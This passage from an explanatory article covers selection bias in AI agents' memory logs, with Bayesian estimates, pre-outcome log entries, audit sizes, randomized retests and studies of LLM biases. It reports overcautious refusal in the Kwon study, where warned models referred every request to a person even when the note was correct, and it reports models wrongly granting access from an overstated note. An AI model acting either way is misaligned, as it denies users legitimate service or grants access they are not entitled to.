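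| Record | Plain success rate | Estimate with Beta(1, 1) | Estimate with Beta(6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 67% | 64% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 80% | 69% |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 96% | 94% |

The prior matters less as results accumulate, so it can correct for a small sample but not for selection bias. With either prior, the estimate for the store of 540 successes and 120 failures remains above 81 percent, and the calculation assigns it little uncertainty.

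To correct for selection, the update has to include the probability that each result was stored. If a success is three times as likely to be stored as a failure, the chance that a stored record is a success is 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*), not the true success rate *p*. Starting from Beta(1, 1), three stored successes then give an estimate of 71 percent instead of 80. If failures are never stored, every stored record is a success whatever the value of *p*, so the estimate stays at 50 percent. The number of stored successes is then evidence about the success rate only if the agent also knows how many times it tried.

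A plain success rate ranks a memory that helped in its only trial above one that helped in 97 of 100, as Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory as Belief*. In their system, BEAM, a small model reads the current task and a stored memory, then estimates a beta distribution for the chance that the memory will help. BEAM draws a random value from each distribution and favors memories with high draws. A memory with little evidence has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another trial. After each task, BEAM reruns the task, leaving out one memory at a time, to see which memories made a difference.

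BEAM had the highest average score across five reasoning and coding benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it scored 53.4 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for the best of the other memory systems, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it scored 54.6 percent, compared with 52.1 percent.

But BEAM doesn't correct for selective recording. Its calculations have no term for the chance that an outcome goes missing, and none was needed in its tests, because every task had a known answer and the system got feedback each time. If an agent's failed runs crashed before they reached the log, BEAM would receive skewed results, and its distributions would narrow around the wrong value.

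The random draws reduce one kind of selection by giving a memory a chance to recover from early bad luck. But a memory gets no trial unless it ranks among the six that best match the task, a limit that Behnam and Wang address with their reserved places. BEAM also writes new memories by comparing several attempts at the same task, and its instructions favor the successful attempts when they conflict with failed ones. That is sensible for writing advice, but the resulting memories don't show how many attempts failed.

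## What to record so that failures and untried options leave a trace

Correcting a skewed log usually requires facts that nobody recorded when the agent made its decisions, such as how many attempts it made and how likely it was to choose each option. These facts are easy to record at the time but often impossible to recover later. The program that runs the agent can record them by writing a log entry before the agent acts and adding the result afterwards.

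### An entry written before the outcome

Suppose the agent that looks after nightly data jobs is about to patch a script. The table shows the entry and the error each field prevents.

| Field | Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Sales import failed, 3 November, 02:14 | A run that crashes leaves no record |
| Options considered | Patch the script; rerun the job | Rejected options disappear |
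| Option chosen | Patch the script | The wrong option gets credit for the result |
| Probability of choosing it | 0.95 (no coin flip) | Nobody can weight the results correctly |
| Forecast of success | 0.80 | Overconfidence goes unmeasured |
| Outcome due | 10 November, when the finance team checks the week's sales | A slow failure counts as a success |
| Status | Pending | An unknown result counts as a success |

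On 10 November the program changes the status to success, failure or unknown. If the finance team never checked the figures, the status becomes unknown, even if nobody complained. The agent's own opinion doesn't determine the status either. Asadolahi and colleagues found that when a memory favored records with high self-assigned grades, the wrong records reused most also tended to be the most overrated.

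The team should calculate success rates only from decisions whose due date has passed. A bad patch may cause a complaint the next morning, while a good one stays pending for a week, so counting entries as soon as they settle would overstate the failure rate. Valuing trades on fixed dates avoids the same problem.

The forecast lets the team compare what the agent expected with what happened. If the agent gave each of 100 patches a 0.80 chance of working and only 60 worked, the team knows how far to discount the next such forecast. It also preserves what the agent believed before it knew the result, which helps a model that later writes a lesson to tell bad luck from a bad decision.

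The probability that a model would choose an option may be unknown, even to the model, so the program should control part of the choice. In this example, the program follows the agent's recommendation on 90 percent of jobs and picks either of the two options with equal probability on the other 10 percent, which are selected at random. This gives the recommended option a probability of 0.90 + 0.05, or 0.95. The entry still can't include an option the agent never thought of, but the team can supply a standard list of options for recurring decisions.

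### Counts that outlast the records

Before anyone deletes a full record, the program should add the decision to a count for its type, option, status and month. The count for patching might be 240 attempts, with 144 successes, 60 failures and 36 unknown results. The success rate is then between 60 and 75 percent, depending on the unknown results, even if only a dozen of the full records survive. The owner of the health-records agent could have used such counts to cut its store to 248 records without losing track of its success rate. Monthly counts would also show a decline in the success rate, which can't be seen in a store that keeps only successes.

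*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system in IBM products that keeps part of this information. A model writes one to three lessons from each run, then merges them into a smaller set of guidelines, each of which records how many lessons support it. This count helps distinguish a guideline based on one run from one based on 50. But it leaves out attempts that produced no supporting lesson, so a guideline with 12 supporting lessons could come from 12 runs or from 200. The system can choose which guidelines to show the agent only if the merging preserves their links to the original lessons.

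An agent can still follow bad advice when the counts are shown beside it. In *Lessons from Luck*, a lesson written after a chance failure led some models to choose the worse tool even though they could see complete counts for both.

### How many cases to audit

An audit sample is a set of cases picked at random whose true outcomes somebody checks, whatever the log says about them. If the true success rate is *p* and the team checks *n* cases, the result will be within this margin of the truth about 95 percent of the time:

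margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Cases checked | Margin at a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 900 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The size of the log hardly matters, because 100 cases are about as informative about a million decisions as about 10,000.

In the opening example, patching saved time only if its success rate was above 67 percent. The true rate was 60 percent, but the agent's log was consistent with any rate from 54 to 88 percent. An audit of 100 decisions would typically give a range of about 50 to 70 percent, which still includes 67. An audit of 400 would typically give about 55 to 65 percent, which is low enough to show that patching didn't save time.

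The team can get the same answer with less work by auditing a random sample of only the 340 decisions with no recorded outcome. If it checks 50 of them and finds 9 successes, it can estimate that 18 percent of the missing cases succeeded. The overall rate is then 54 + 0.18 × 34, or about 60 percent, with a margin of about 4 points. The margin is small because the sampling error applies to only a third of the decisions. This method requires a list of the decisions with missing outcomes, which the entries written in advance provide. It also requires the recorded outcomes to be right, so if the agent graded itself, the team has to sample those as well.

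Whoever checks the cases needs evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as the payment system's records or the finance team's figures. A second model reading the same log may repeat the first one's mistakes. If the checker can't establish a case's outcome, the case should stay in the results as unknown. Replacing it with an easier one would bring back the selection bias that the audit was meant to avoid.

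Small audits often miss rare failures. If an action fails in 1 percent of attempts, an audit of 100 cases will find no failures about 37 percent of the time. Finding no failures in 100 cases rules out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

### Retesting rejected options

An audit can show whether a patch worked, but usually not whether a rerun would have worked that night. To learn that, the agent has to try reruns sometimes. In the example, the coin flips ensure that this happens at a known rate. Over 1,000 failed jobs, the program flips a coin about 100 times and sends about 50 jobs to the option the agent didn't recommend.

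Suppose the agent abandoned reruns after two early failures and now always recommends patching, which works 60 percent of the time. If reruns really work 40 percent of the time, the 50 retests cause about 10 extra failures. If reruns work 70 percent of the time, the retests prevent about 5 failures, and switching to reruns would prevent about 100 over the next 1,000 jobs. With 50 trials, the margin of error is 13 points, so the retests can't reliably show that 70 percent is better than 60. But they would show that the agent was wrong to abandon reruns, and would justify testing them more often. An agent that makes only 20 of these decisions a month would get about one retest a month, so it would learn very slowly.

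The downward bias that Nie and colleagues found in plain averages remains even if the agent occasionally picks an option at random. The team should therefore estimate success rates only from the trials where the option was picked at random, since an option's past results don't affect how many of those it gets. The entry notes whether the pick was random so that the team can identify these trials.

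*Belief Memory* proposes a more targeted kind of retest. When a connection to an outside service keeps timing out, the system assigns a probability to each explanation, such as a temporary limit on requests, then tries the service again and updates the probabilities. The system can recover from a temporary fault sooner than if it decided whether to retry by coin flip, but this depends on the model generating the right explanations.

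Retesting is unacceptable where a failure could do serious harm. Ten extra failures in a sales import may waste 20 hours of work, but a failed payroll job could leave hundreds of people without wages. A hospital shouldn't give patients a treatment it believes is worse just to improve an agent's log. The program should then set the retest probability to zero and record the zero, so that nobody takes the missing results as evidence that the option fails. The team can instead try the option on a copy of the data or on past cases, though it may still fail on a live system. Retests on harmless jobs don't show whether the option is safe for payroll, since payroll jobs may fail for different reasons.

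### Whether a warning is enough

People don't correct well for missing information, so just adding a sentence to the agent's prompt saying that its records leave out failures may not be enough. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial share of participants estimated an average directly from the information in front of them. In the investment experiments by Barron, Gödker and their colleagues, explaining the selection in advance didn't solve the problem.

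Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for survivorship bias. The model had to pick good cases from a mixture of good and bad ones. In one version of the task, it learned what percentage of the good cases and what percentage of the bad cases had a certain trait. Both figures lay between 90 and 95 percent, so the trait was almost useless for telling them apart. In the other version, the model learned only the figure for the good cases. It then rated the trait's importance on a seven-point scale. The bias score was

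(rating with good cases only − rating with both) / the larger of the two ratings

A model that gave a 6 without the figure for the bad cases and a 2 with it would score 0.67. The highest possible score was 0.86, and the average was 0.41. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.82, GPT-4o 0.79, and GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.01.

The low score doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned better, because a model that rates a useless trait highly in both versions also scores zero. To score 0.79, GPT-4o must have given an average rating of no more than about 1.5 when given both figures, so it correctly identified the trait as useless. It went wrong when the figure for the bad cases was missing, which is a good reason to record failures.

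These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the survivorship test on models from 2025 or 2026. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reran parts of the same benchmark on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but survivorship wasn't among the six biases it tested. Framing, in which a model's answer depends on how the same facts are worded, had also averaged 0.41 in 2024, but it leaned the opposite way in the newer models. The 2024 survivorship scores may be just as poor a guide to current models. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases that Kraishan tested.

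In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 percent, but in one comparison models found inserted lines almost perfectly. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7 percent on average. A memory system could leave a similar short marker where it deletes a failed run. Nobody has shown that this improves an agent's decisions, and unlike the models in the benchmark, an agent reading its own store has no original to compare it with.

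Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in models that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored a flawed note below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time when the note contained something false, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it left something out. Guessing would give 50 percent. Rewording the prompt didn't produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note worked better, but the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9 percent of notes with omissions. This kind of check is easier on an agent's log, because an ordinary program can list every entry that has no outcome.

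Models do better with a specific hint than when left to notice the problem themselves. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 15 statistical traps, including selection bias. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 60.7 percent with strong hints in the questions and 17.8 percent without hints. When it could write and run code, it scored 32.8 percent without hints. These are averages over all 15 traps, so they don't show how well it handled selection bias.

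Instructions can also improve how models look for evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of trying to disprove it. Instructions designed to help people avoid this habit raised the share of rules the models discovered from 42 to 56 percent.

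A general warning about memory can fail to prevent errors, or it can stop a model from acting on correct notes. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a stored note that overstated a user's access rights, then had them decide on the user's requests. Without a warning, all five wrongly granted 77 percent of requests. Labeling the note "unverified" cut this to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. Telling the models not to trust the note stopped the wrong grants, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the note was correct. When three of the models could check the note against a reliable directory, they decided every request correctly. The directory was always right in this test, but a second source may be wrong in practice.

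Even if a model treats a warning about missing failures as true, it can't calculate a success rate without the number of missing failures. A count of all attempts or the result of an audit supplies that number.

### Storage, privacy and longer prompts

Storing every run in full can be expensive. A run of 50,000 tokens is about 200 kilobytes as plain text, so a million runs take about 200 gigabytes. But an entry like the one for the sales import takes less than a kilobyte, so a million of them fit in a gigabyte. A system that deletes full records to save money can therefore still afford to keep the entries.

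The tianpan.co blog post *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* recommends keeping every run with an error and a random 1 to 5 percent of ordinary successful runs, with a limit on the number kept for each type of failure. It criticizes the common practice of choosing a random 1 percent of runs at the start, because a type of failure has to occur about 100 times before the team can expect one example. The objection is a good one for studying failures, but a random 1 percent is still a fair sample for estimating rates.

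The recommended method skews the store toward failures instead of successes. If 9,500 of 10,000 runs succeed, and the team keeps all 500 failures and 2 percent of the successes, only 190 of the 690 stored runs will be successes, or about 28 percent. The team can recover the true rate of 95 percent if each record includes its chance of being kept. Limiting how many failures of each type are kept makes that chance harder to work out, so the team should also keep counts of all runs, including those it doesn't store.

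Privacy is a stronger objection, because failed support conversations and medical queries can contain sensitive details, and keeping them longer increases the harm if they leak. The log entry doesn't need the conversation, so the team can delete the text once the outcome is settled and the audit is finished. The team should update the counts before deleting anything, because dissatisfied customers may be more likely to ask for deletion, and failures would then be undercounted. A count can still identify someone if it describes a single unusual case, so the team may have to merge small categories. Following up with customers for an audit also means keeping their contact details until the outcome is due, which some companies may decide isn't justified.

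None of this requires the agent to read the whole log. A program can do the counting and add the totals to the prompt in one line, which takes less space than a single past run. The agent can still retrieve a few full records as examples, and how many it should see depends on the model, according to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*
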